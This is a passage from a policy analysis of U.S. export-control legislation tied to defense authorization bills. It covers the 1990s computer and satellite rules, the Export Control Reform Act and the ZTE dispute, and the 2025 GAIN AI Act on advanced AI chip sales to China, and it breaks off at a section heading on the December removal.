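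Raising the MTOPS limit could not fix the measure itself, which depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and left out memory and the connections between processors. Buyers could also link ordinary computers into a cluster, and by 2000 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. GAO concluded that year that controlling individual machines was ineffective. But an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, cited in GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), found that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. In 2006 Bush replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops.

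The executive could also raise the threshold too far. Bush's report for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS named ten companies that would be selling servers of about that power in early 2002, but GAO contacted them and found only one that was making such a server. Clinton's August 2000 report had discussed only 22 of 172 known military uses of computers up to the new threshold. GAO still found the required analysis incomplete in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006). Congress had given itself time to review each increase, but it rarely received the security assessment it needed to do so.

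### The satellite rule

In the mid-1990s the Commerce Department licensed exports of commercial communications satellites, and Chinese rockets launched some American satellites. After some of these launches failed, two manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate the causes. Members of Congress feared that the companies had given China information useful for its missiles, an allegation that the Los Angeles Times (2000) described as widely disputed.

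Congress responded with section 1513 of the *Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999* (1998), Public Law 105-261, which moved commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list. The State Department administers that list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The House approved the final bill by 373 to 50, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > House > Vote 1078*. The transfer took effect in March 1999. The president could decide which department's rules applied to other civilian goods with military uses. Satellites were the only such goods that a statute required the government to control as weapons, as the U.S. Departments of Defense and State (2012) told Congress.

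The American share of the world satellite market then fell sharply, though estimates vary. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites a drop from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The Space Review puts the average before the change at 83 percent and the later share at 50 percent. Issue Number One (2012) reported an industry association's figures of 75 percent in 1995 and 25 percent in 2005. Foreign manufacturers advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no American parts and so needed no State Department license.

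Via Satellite (2000) said that export controls were clearly hurting the American satellite industry, but that nobody could say exactly how much of its lost market share was due to them. It also reported that world revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. A smaller market would explain lower American sales but not a lower American share. In a survey reported by Defense Daily, more than 90 percent of American manufacturers saw a connection between export controls and the industry's decline, but they also had an interest in looser rules.

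The best evidence that the rule reduced American sales comes from Chinese satellite operators, which, according to The Space Review, stopped buying satellites subject to American export rules and bought European ones instead. Congress had wanted to keep the technology from China, so the lost sales were partly a result it had chosen. The speed of the switch also suggests that European manufacturers were already strong competitors and might have gained some market share without the rule.

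By December 2000 some of the rule's staunchest supporters were conceding that Congress might have gone too far, the Los Angeles Times reported. The rule lasted another twelve years. In the fiscal 2010 NDAA, Congress asked the Defense and State Departments for a study. In their interim report in May 2011, the departments found that commercial communications satellites could leave the munitions list, under certain conditions, without threatening national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The final report followed in April 2012. In the fiscal 2013 NDAA, which became law in January 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to move satellites off the list but kept a ban on exporting them to China.

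### Tiahrt's argument against chip riders

In the conservative outlet Townhall, Tiahrt says that members of Congress acted in good faith in 1998 but gave foreign companies a reason to build satellites without American parts. He expects the same effect from the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would add license requirements for chips; the MATCH Act, which would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment; and the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms in chips. Customers could switch to Chinese suppliers and be hard to win back. Tiahrt notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He wants Congress to pass the NDAA without export provisions and the government to focus on catching smugglers.

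He has good reason to say that a statute can long outlast its support. The executive branch dropped the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, whereas correcting the satellite rule took more than fourteen years and another defense bill. Supporters of the chip bills would reply that they want limits that last because they don't trust the executive to keep its own. But lasting limits are an advantage only if Congress sets the right ones, and even supporters of the 1998 satellite rule began to doubt it within about two years.

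The markets are less comparable, because the satellite rule applied to sales to allies. A French or Canadian operator could avoid trouble by not using American parts, but a limit on selling advanced chips to China gives a data center in France no such reason to avoid American chips. Tiahrt's warning applies better to bills that would burden chip sales to many countries or press allied equipment makers to follow American rules.

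Tiahrt's Huawei figures cover processors shipped inside China, so they do not show that customers elsewhere are leaving American suppliers. They also come from a period when the executive branch set the controls and was approving H200 sales to China, so it is hard to infer from them what a statute would add. Congress loosened the satellite rule after the Defense and State Departments had found that it could do so safely, and Tiahrt cites no comparable finding for AI chips.

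He does not discuss the computer rule, which is the closer precedent because it limited computing power and applied only to countries of concern. It had serious faults, including a threshold that a single mass-market chip exceeded in less than three years. But presidents could raise the threshold without a new law, and did so five times while the satellite rule stayed in place. Together, the two cases are a good argument against a chip limit that only Congress can change, but a much weaker one against putting any chip limit in the NDAA.

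## The Export Control Reform Act in the fiscal 2019 defense bill

In 2018 Congress included the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in the defense bill for fiscal 2019. ECRA gave the executive branch permanent authority over exports of civilian goods with military uses. Unlike the computer and satellite rules of the 1990s, which set exact limits, it left most of the details to the executive branch. The Senate's version of the bill would also have stopped President Trump from lifting penalties on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. Negotiators dropped that provision and kept ECRA, which BIS has used since 2022 to limit exports of AI chips.

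### Export controls on emergency powers

The previous law, the Export Administration Act of 1979, had an expiry date, and Congress often failed to renew it in time. Presidents then kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president regulate foreign trade after declaring a national emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), presidents relied on IEEPA from 1994 to 2018, apart from ten months in 2000 and 2001 when Congress revived the old act. The computer and satellite rules were therefore additions to a system whose main statute had lapsed.

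The arrangement worked, but the president had to renew the emergency every year, and IEEPA set the penalties for illegal exports. ECRA ended this reliance on emergency powers and has no expiry date. It changed much less for exporters. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) concluded that the act mostly wrote existing BIS practice into law and did not alter the licensing policy for any country.

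### How two bills became one title

Ed Royce, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced ECRA on 15 February 2018, and the committee marked it up on 17 April. Royce told the committee that the bill would close gaps through which China could obtain "artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors".

Meanwhile, Senator John Cornyn was promoting the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which would strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. As introduced, FIRRMA would also have let CFIUS review some investments by American companies abroad, such as joint ventures that transferred sensitive technology to a foreign partner.

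Critics thought this part of the bill covered both too much and too little. CFIUS would have had to examine many harmless ventures, yet a company that could not put a chip design into a Chinese joint venture could still have sold the design to the same partner outright. According to Akin Gump, the solution that emerged from the hearings was to leave such transfers to the export control system, which applies to any kind of transaction, and to require the agencies running it to look harder for new technologies that needed control. That requirement became section 1758 of ECRA and linked the two bills.

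The Senate put FIRRMA into its defense bill as Title XVII and passed the bill by 85 to 10 on 18 June (Zengerle and Stone, 2018, *Senate passes defense bill, battle looms with Trump over China's ZTE*). The House passed its own FIRRMA on 26 June as a separate bill, H.R. 5841, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The House bill contained the fuller rewrite of export control law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA)*.

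A formal conference then reconciled the House and Senate texts. U.S. Congress' *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference* (2018) explains that the Senate had replaced the whole House defense bill with its own, and that the conferees replaced both with a third version. That version, published on 23 July, had FIRRMA as Subtitle A of Title XVII and ECRA as Subtitle B. The House approved it by 359 to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10. Trump signed it on 13 August, and it became Public Law 115-232.

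The defense bill came from the Armed Services Committees, but other committees had done much of the work on export controls and investment reviews. House Foreign Affairs had marked up the export text, House Financial Services had reported H.R. 5841, and Senate Banking had held a hearing on investment reviews in January. The defense bill suited both measures because the Senate had already put FIRRMA in it, so the House could add its export text without waiting for the Senate to take up another bill. Both measures also dealt with China's access to militarily important technology. The president reportedly endorsed FIRRMA as an alternative to proposing new restrictions on Chinese investment.

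### What ECRA lets the executive do

The act's opening statement of policy says the government should use export controls only after considering their effect on the American economy, and "only to the extent necessary" to protect national security or advance foreign policy. The purposes include keeping American forces technically superior, preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction and protecting human rights. The statement also says that controls imposed by the United States alone generally work less well when the same item is widely available from foreign suppliers.

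Under the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), the executive may use its authority only to further "all of the objectives" in this statement. This limit is less strict than it looks because the objectives can conflict. Supporters and opponents of a ban on chip sales to China can both quote the statement, since a ban might preserve military superiority but also cost American companies revenue that pays for research, which could weaken the American leadership in technology that the statement also calls for.

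The act's main power covers the export of any commodity, software or technology under American jurisdiction, including later transfers from one foreign country to another. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, that also counts as an export. The Secretary of Commerce keeps one list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and uses that threaten American security. Congress did not name any chip or set a performance level in the act. The secretary can add an item by regulation or notify an individual company that it needs a license, as the government did with Nvidia for its H20 chip in April 2025.

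A second power covers what Americans do, wherever they are and even if they export nothing. It applies to work related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants that make ingredients for chemical weapons, and foreign maritime nuclear projects. ECRA added work for foreign military intelligence services. Kevin Wolf, who used to oversee export controls at the Commerce Department, gave the example of an American helping a Chinese military intelligence agency operate a commercial satellite. The American would need a license even if no controlled equipment, software or technology changed hands.

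ECRA largely kept the existing licensing system, in which the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review applications to Commerce. Congress suggested but did not require a decision within 30 days. In 2019 BIS reviewed 32,993 applications to export physical goods. It approved 85.2 percent, returned 13.3 percent without action and refused just over 1 percent. The refusal rate was low partly because exporters often don't apply when they expect a refusal. Only 0.4 percent of American exports by value needed a license.

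The act did add a reason for refusal. Commerce must turn down an export that would do significant harm to the American defense industry, for example by making a product harder for the Pentagon to buy. (The GAIN AI Act would have amended ECRA to protect American chip buyers in general.)

ECRA also bars the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application. The law does not define "fee", so it is unclear whether the ban applies to the share of H20 revenue that Nvidia agreed to give the government.

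Under the act, a person who willfully breaks the rules can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and fined up to $1 million. The maximum civil fine is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an exporter who illegally shipped $50 million of chips could owe $100 million. Commerce can also bar violators from exporting controlled items, and its agents may carry firearms, make arrests and run undercover investigations.

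Companies have few ways to resist a new control. ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to invite public comment before issuing rules and lets people challenge those rules in court. A chipmaker that thought BIS had ignored the policy statement could not sue under that law. ECRA makes an exception for civil penalties, which Commerce can impose only after offering a hearing.

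### The search for emerging and foundational technologies

Section 1758 requires the president to run a continuing process, involving Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing rules don't control. The agencies must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, whether a control would slow its development in the United States, and whether the control would keep it from spreading. They must also give the public a chance to comment.

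Commerce then writes the control, which must at least require a license for exports to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The State Department proposes the same control to the international groups that coordinate export rules. If the relevant group has not adopted it after three years, the United States decides whether to continue alone. CFIUS also treats an identified technology as "critical" when a foreign buyer wants a stake in a company that works on it.

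Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational", and it set no deadline for the first control. Commerce does not have to require a license for the sale of a finished product that a company generally offers to its customers. An AI chip is a finished product, so the section was better suited to controlling the knowledge needed to design and make chips than the chips themselves.

In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology, including AI, microprocessors, robotics and biotechnology. Industry groups urged it to keep any controls narrow, and it did. In January 2020 BIS restricted software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery, using a procedure for temporary controls it had created in 2012. Another rule that year covered certain chambers for growing biological agents. BIS also adopted controls the United States had agreed on with other governments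 in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries. Some of these covered chipmaking tools, such as software for designing the masks used in the most advanced lithography.

By June 2021, nearly three years after ECRA became law, BIS had issued four final rules on emerging technologies. It had not yet controlled any foundational technologies, and it had not asked the public how to identify them until August 2020.

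Some members of Congress objected to this pace. The House Republicans' China Task Force argued that it hindered CFIUS's screening of foreign investments, since part of FIRRMA depended on BIS identifying the technologies first. BIS maintained that its controls agreed through Wassenaar in 2019 also counted, because it had adopted them "in a manner contemplated by ECRA". In May 2022 it proposed to stop sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational", which were hard to tell apart because Congress had not defined them.

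BIS had a reasonable case for moving slowly on emerging technologies, because the act requires public comment and describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind, and both take time. Its case was weaker on foundational technologies, where it took two years just to ask for suggestions. But Congress had made delay easy by setting no deadline. The U.S. Code showed no amendment to the section as of April 2026.

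### Chip controls without a new vote

BIS did not need section 1758 to control AI chips. Akin Gump pointed out in 2018 that the administration would have had the same authority without it. The section only ordered BIS to make a special effort and set standards for doing so.

The October 2022 rules relied on ECRA's general powers. BIS added advanced chips to the control list and required licenses for exports to Chinese supercomputers and certain chip factories, both ordinary uses of the act. It also required licenses for Americans who helped those factories. This was a broader reading of the act, since chipmaking is not among the activities of Americans that Congress listed. BIS argued that such help could end up supporting weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which are on Congress's list.

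Because ordinary rulemaking procedure did not apply, BIS could put the rules into effect within two weeks and take comments afterward. Before changing the export regulations, the president must notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs Committees and explain why, but ECRA does not require either committee to agree. Under the 1997 computer law, by contrast, presidents had to wait months to raise a threshold.

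The process that Congress had ordered produced a handful of narrow controls in its first three years. When an administration wanted far broader controls, it used the discretion Congress had granted to impose them almost immediately.

### The ZTE provision

ZTE had admitted violating American sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and then broke the settlement agreement. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned it from buying American parts for seven years, a penalty that would effectively have put it out of business. Trump was seeking China's help with North Korea and trying to settle a trade dispute. On 13 May he wrote on Twitter that he was working with President Xi Jinping to save the company, adding, "Too many jobs in China lost."

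The administration agreed to lift the ban in return for $1.4 billion in fines, a new board and a compliance office overseen by US-approved staff, according to the South China Morning Post's *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate bill that allows ZTE to survive*. Many members of Congress thought the deal left the security risk in place, since American intelligence agencies had warned about ZTE for years.

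Senators Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote an amendment to the defense bill that would restore the ban if Trump lifted it before the bill became law. Their cosponsors included the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and the Republican Marco Rubio. The provision, which became section 6702 of the Senate bill, also generally barred officials from changing penalties on Chinese telecommunications companies for a year, FreightWaves reported. The bill's managers included it in the manager's amendment. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross lobbied senators against it late on the Monday of the vote, but the Senate passed the bill with the provision in it.

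The following week the White House said it "strongly objects" to the section, arguing that the provision would "disturb the traditional allocation of powers" between Congress and the executive. It also argued, The Hill reported, that export penalties are meant to change companies' behavior. The second argument has some force, because a company has less reason to accept American supervision if no official can lift its penalty in return. However, ZTE had already broken one agreement of this kind.

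The senators seemed to be in a strong position, since 85 votes would have been enough to override a veto. But the House bill banned only government business with ZTE. A Republican aide told the Washington Examiner that the White House had pressed House Republicans to leave the penalties out (*Republicans stripped ZTE penalties from defense bill, Chuck Schumer says*). In mid-July the administration lifted its ban on U.S. sales to ZTE. A week later, lawmakers said the negotiators had dropped the Senate provision.

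Congressional sources gave a different explanation in Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018). The administration had lifted the ban in exchange for ZTE's agreement to pay a fine, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the government would lose $1.3 billion by restoring the ban and forgoing the fine. The provision therefore needed an offset in mandatory spending, which is rare for an export restriction.

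One of the sources believed there had been such an estimate but thought Democrats had used it as an excuse, since "there are definitely ways to find mandatory money". The sum was small beside a $716 billion defense bill, though savings in the bill's discretionary programs would not have counted as an offset. The cost was probably a real obstacle that negotiators did not much want to overcome once the White House was lobbying against the provision.

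The final bill kept a ban on procurement. According to Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat managing the bill, in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Bill* (2018), federal agencies and their contractors could not buy or use telecommunications equipment from ZTE or Huawei, and agencies could not give grants or loans to organizations that did. The ban also covered video surveillance equipment from several other Chinese companies. ZTE lost some American customers because of the ban but could still buy the American parts it needed to survive.

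Rubio said he was "shocked" by the outcome, and the Republican aide reported fears that it could create enough opposition to defeat the defense bill. But the Senate approved the final version with two more votes than the earlier version that punished ZTE had received.

### Giving power and restricting its use

ECRA and the ZTE provision both had bipartisan support, and both were meant to keep American technology from Chinese companies that might misuse it. The main difference was that ECRA gave the president secure authority and let him decide how to use it, while the ZTE provision would have taken a decision away from him during a negotiation he was conducting personally. Industry also had less reason to oppose ECRA, which left existing licensing policy alone. If the ZTE provision had restored the ban, ZTE's American suppliers would have lost a large customer.

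This is only one comparison, and the ZTE provision was unusual in singling out a company and carrying a price. Congress had successfully restricted a president in 1998, when it moved satellites to the munitions list. ECRA also contains some firm duties. For example, Commerce must refuse to license work by Americans that would make a material contribution to a missile or a chemical weapon. But almost nobody in Washington wants to export those weapons, whereas presidents have had commercial and diplomatic reasons to allow sales of telecommunications parts and AI chips to China.

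There is a good case for leaving such decisions to the executive. BIS can act on classified information and revise a technical threshold much faster than Congress can, and the number written into statute in the 1997 computer rule quickly became outdated. The risk, as the ZTE case illustrates, is that a president may be willing to trade a security measure for other goals.

ECRA also removed some of Congress's earlier checks on the executive. Under the 1979 act, controls adopted for foreign policy reasons lapsed each year unless the administration extended them and reported to Congress on their purpose, and the Secretary of Commerce had to testify about them annually. ECRA instead requires a yearly written report. It also has no expiration date, so presidents don't need Congress to renew the authority.

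Congress can grant the president power more easily than it can take it back. It could pass ECRA with ordinary majorities because Trump was willing to sign it, but a law that limits the president needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. ECRA let BIS restrict AI chips in 2022 and later approve H200 sales to China because it sets no performance level above which BIS must refuse a license. Members who want such a level have to pass it over the president's objections or attach it to a bill he is unwilling to veto.

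## The GAIN AI Act and its removal from the fiscal 2026 defense bill

ECRA does not specify when BIS must refuse to license an AI chip, and in 2025 a group of senators tried to use the defense bill to add such a rule. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have blocked sales of advanced chips to China unless the seller had first offered them to American buyers. The Senate passed the measure as part of its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA on 9 October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final bill two months later.

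### Which chips and which countries

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren filed the measure as an amendment on 2 September. Its text, in the Congressional Record's *SA 3714* (2025), would have added a section to ECRA directly after the one on emerging technologies. The new section covered any chip that met at least one of these tests, and any product containing such a chip:

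- a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more;
- a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, or a combined bandwidth of 1,700.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Bandwidth is how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory or other chips. The H20 was just below the TPP limit of 2,400, but the rule would still have covered it because of its high memory bandwidth, as Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) pointed out.

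Accounts of the measure disagreed about which foreign sales it covered. Tom's Hardware wrote that American buyers would come before buyers in Britain and other allied countries. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigned for the measure, described its scope in two ways. In early September, MacKenzie wrote for the group in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* that it covered sales "abroad". After the Senate vote, MacKenzie wrote in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that it covered sales to "countries of concern".

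Much of the confusion arose because the Banks-Warren text's license requirement covered far more countries than its priority for American buyers. A seller would have needed a license to ship a covered chip anywhere except to three groups of countries in the BIS regulations, which include Britain, Germany and Japan. American buyers would have had priority only over buyers in a country under a "comprehensive" American arms embargo or in a "country of concern". A chipmaker would therefore have needed only a license to sell to Malaysia, but both a license and proof that American buyers had come first to sell to China.

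The amendment defined countries of concern as those that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. Djibouti, which has a Chinese naval base, would presumably have qualified. Exporters might have struggled to apply this definition, since the amendment neither named the countries nor required the director to publish the assessments.

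The Senate passed a later version of the text as part of a substitute for the whole defense bill. Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, offered the substitute, and the Congressional Record (2025) for 9 October shows that he had modified it by then, so the wording on countries may also have changed. But Banks said on a podcast in September that the measure concerned exports "to China or other adversarial countries", and ARI described it the same way after the vote. The Senate's version therefore probably gave American buyers priority over Chinese buyers but not over allied ones.

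In a 5 September letter to congressional leaders, Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, warned that the measure would extend restrictions to "more than 140 new countries". The wide license requirement also helps explain this figure, which is plausible as a count of places where sellers would newly have needed a license. It is far higher than the number of countries under an American arms embargo, about two dozen.

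Tom's Hardware also reported that the measure would ban exports of every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, wherever the buyer was. The Banks-Warren amendment says that the government should deny licenses for such chips, but only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force.

### What a seller had to certify

A company applying to sell covered chips to China had to certify all of the following:

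- It had published a notice of the planned sale, including the price and quantity, and had given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms. It had also preferred any American who asked.
- It had no backlog of American requests for the same chip or a comparable one.
- It could not foresee that the sale would cause such a backlog or reduce the production capacity available for American customers.
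- It was not offering foreign buyers a better price or better terms than Americans.

The version that the Senate passed also required the seller to affirm that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. This would have been hard to promise honestly, because a Chinese cloud company can rent the same chip to a customer in Shanghai one day and to one in Jakarta the next, and Nvidia would have no way of knowing.

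Under the amendment, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS "shall deny" any application that lacked the certification. This was stricter than BIS's usual "presumption of denial", which lets officials make exceptions. BIS could still refuse a license for other reasons even if the certification was complete. The amendment gave BIS 90 days to write the rules, including penalties for false statements, and to set up an online portal where sellers would post their planned sales and Americans would place their requests.

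### One order under the rule

Suppose Nvidia had agreed to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese internet company for $12,000 each. It would have posted the price and quantity on the portal and waited three weeks. If an American university had asked for 200 of the chips during that time and a startup had asked for 1,800, both at $12,000 each, Nvidia would have had to give them preference, leaving 8,000 for the Chinese company.

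Nvidia must then check for a backlog. If an American cloud company is still waiting for 5,000 H200s, and BIS regards the H200 as "comparable" to the H20, Nvidia cannot make the certification and BIS must refuse the whole license. The Chinese company would not get the remaining 8,000 chips, even though no American buyer had asked for them.

Even without a backlog, Nvidia could not certify the sale if it expected that making the H20s would use production capacity needed for American orders. It also could not offer the Chinese company a discount to $11,000 unless American buyers got the same price. Once Nvidia met these conditions, BIS would decide under its normal policy whether the Chinese company should have the chips.

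Much therefore depended on how BIS defined "backlog" and "comparable", which the amendment left to the regulations. Neuffer argued that because many chips are made to order, their normal production time could count as a backlog. He also argued that any American could hold up an export indefinitely just by showing interest in the chips. The amendment gave Americans a deadline for answering a notice, but it set no standard for how serious a request had to be to count toward a backlog. The industry's complaint on this point was reasonable, although the regulations could have dealt with it.

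### The route through the Senate

Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). By 2 September it was in a draft of the manager's amendment to the defense bill. Wicker formally proposed the amendment on 4 September, along with several other export control and sanctions provisions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025).

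The measure's supporters had an advantage because it was already in the text that senators were debating. They did not have to win a separate vote to add it, and opponents had to persuade Wicker or the Senate to remove it. Neuffer complained that its sponsors had bypassed "the regular order of a committee review process", which would have given chipmakers a chance to publicly point out problems such as the missing definition of a backlog.

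In September, supporters pressed Senate leaders to keep the provision, calling it "measured, technical, and time-sensitive", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). Senator Jim Banks's office noted in a press release that Tom Cotton, the third-ranking Senate Republican, had endorsed it. Meanwhile, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was urging Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

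The Senate passed its defense bill by 77 to 20 on 9 October with GAIN in it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called this a setback for the industry. But the 77 votes were for the whole defense bill, so they do not show how many senators supported GAIN. According to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, GAIN passed in a package of "noncontroversial" amendments. However, the White House and the country's largest chipmaker were trying to stop it.

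In the House, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the measure as a floor amendment. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) has nearly the same text as the Banks-Warren version but defines the chips somewhat more broadly. The Rules Committee did not allow a vote on the amendment, and the House passed its defense bill without it on 10 September. Neither chamber held a recorded vote on GAIN alone in 2025.

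### The November rewrite

On 6 November, during negotiations on the defense bill, Banks and Warren introduced a revised GAIN AI Act as a separate bill. Their cosponsors were Cotton, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, and Senators Dave McCormick and Chris Coons. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) kept the 15-day notice and the automatic refusal but changed many of the features chipmakers had attacked.

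| | September amendment | November bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | All chips above the thresholds | Only chips for data centers |
| Who needs a license | Sellers to any country outside three exempt groups | Sellers to companies based in a country of concern, or with a parent there |
| Countries of concern | Depends on intelligence assessments | Listed groups that include China, Hong Kong and Macau |
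| Backlog | No definition | Documented orders that the seller cannot fill within normal lead times |
| Future shortages | No time limit | Within 12 months of the sale |
| Notice to American buyers | Must include price and quantity | Need not reveal prices, customers or contract terms |

An American buyer who asked for the chips would also have had to take real steps to buy them within 15 business days, so a company could no longer block an export by expressing vague interest. In the example, the cloud company's order for 5,000 H200s would stop the Chinese sale only if it was documented, Nvidia was behind on it by normal industry standards, and the two chips used a similar production process or supply.

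The new bill also let "trusted" American companies ship chips to their own data centers outside the countries of concern without the licenses that BIS normally required. In return, a company had to keep most of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership by investors from countries of concern to 10 percent, and submit to yearly checks. Large cloud companies stood to gain from this exemption.

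The rewrite addressed much of Neuffer's letter, but not the basic objection to giving one group of customers a legal right to be served first. The separate bill had little chance of becoming law by itself, but negotiators could have put its milder text in the defense bill instead of the version the Senate had passed.

### Whether American buyers were short of chips

The GAIN AI Act was based on the claim that Americans could not get enough chips. The Banks-Warren amendment stated that demand "far exceeds the supply" and that American buyers were waiting "many months, if not longer". It also said that production for embargoed countries and their partners was using capacity that could have served Americans. Brad Carson, ARI's president, argued that because supply was limited, every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use.

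Nvidia denied this, telling Tom's Hardware that its sales to customers worldwide "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" and that selling the H20 had no effect on its ability to supply its other products. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years, as quoted in trade lawyer Thomas Howell's CSIS article *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*.

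Some of the better evidence against a general shortage came from large buyers. On 30 October, Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, told investors that the bottleneck was perhaps power, though he thought it might later move to chips. A day earlier, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had said that over the past few years the company had been short of space or power rather than processors. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) cited both remarks to argue that policymakers should worry more about electricity. (Brookings discloses that Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors.)

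These remarks do not settle the question for the smaller buyers that GAIN's sponsors said they wanted to help. Amazon and Microsoft buy so many chips that a manufacturer has every reason to serve them first. A university or a startup could wait for months while the largest companies had chips they could not yet plug in. The amendment included no figures for these waits, and both sides relied mostly on public statements from people with an interest in the answer. Delivery times for small orders would have been much more informative.

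Long waits for American buyers would not alone have proved that sales to China caused them, because the chips for the two markets may not have needed the same factory lines, memory and packaging. Nvidia could at least plausibly argue that sales of the H20, which was a generation behind its best chips, did not delay American orders. That argument would have been harder to make for the B30A, a more powerful chip Nvidia was developing for China. MacKenzie noted that the B30A was based on Blackwell, the generation American companies were then buying.

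Nvidia's claim that Americans had all the chips they wanted also slightly weakened its case against the act. If the claim was true, few Americans would have used their right of first refusal, and Nvidia could truthfully have certified that there was no backlog. The act would then have meant some paperwork and a three-week delay per sale. Nvidia would have lost a large part of its Chinese sales only if Americans were waiting for chips, or if BIS defined a backlog so broadly that Nvidia could never rule one out. Such a broad definition was a serious possibility under the September text but much less likely under the November bill.

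### Objections that did not depend on a shortage

Howell also criticized GAIN more broadly as protectionism with little connection to national security. This criticism has considerable merit, because if no American wanted a particular batch of chips, GAIN would have let it go to China, subject to the usual license review, even if the buyer had links to the Chinese military. A security rule would depend first on the chip and the buyer. ARI answered that computing power is itself a source of national strength, so moving chips from Chinese buyers to American ones helps security as well as business. That argument is reasonable, but it holds only if chips are in short supply.

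Howell also objected that GAIN would restrict older chips such as the H20, which he said posed no threat to American security. The government had earlier taken a different view, requiring licenses for H20 sales to China in April 2025.

The Brookings article argued that a right of first refusal spoils negotiations, because a Chinese buyer who knows that an American could take the chips at the last minute might offer less or go to a competitor. This is probably true, though supporters of GAIN would not have minded if Chinese companies found American chips harder to buy. The article also argued that forced disclosure of planned sales would help foreign chipmakers undercut American ones. This was a fair objection to the September amendment, which required sellers to publish their prices, but a much weaker one to the November bill, which did not.

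Sacks cared most about market share. He judged export controls by whether they helped American technology "dominate the world", and he feared that developing countries would end up running on Huawei's systems. He called bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei", which would be filling orders while American companies did paperwork. This objection had some force against the September amendment, which would have required sellers to get a license for many countries that were not hostile to the United States. The November bill removed that requirement for most of them. After that change, his objection applied mainly to sales to China, where the Trump administration wanted American companies to keep some of the market.

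Nvidia compared GAIN to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said was based on "doomer science fiction". Howell made a similar comparison, noting that the rule had aimed to keep at least half of American chip companies' AI-related production for domestic users. Both measures favored American users and required licenses for exports to many countries. But the Diffusion Rule also severely limited exports to most countries outside a small group of close allies, and GAIN did not.

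### The removal in December

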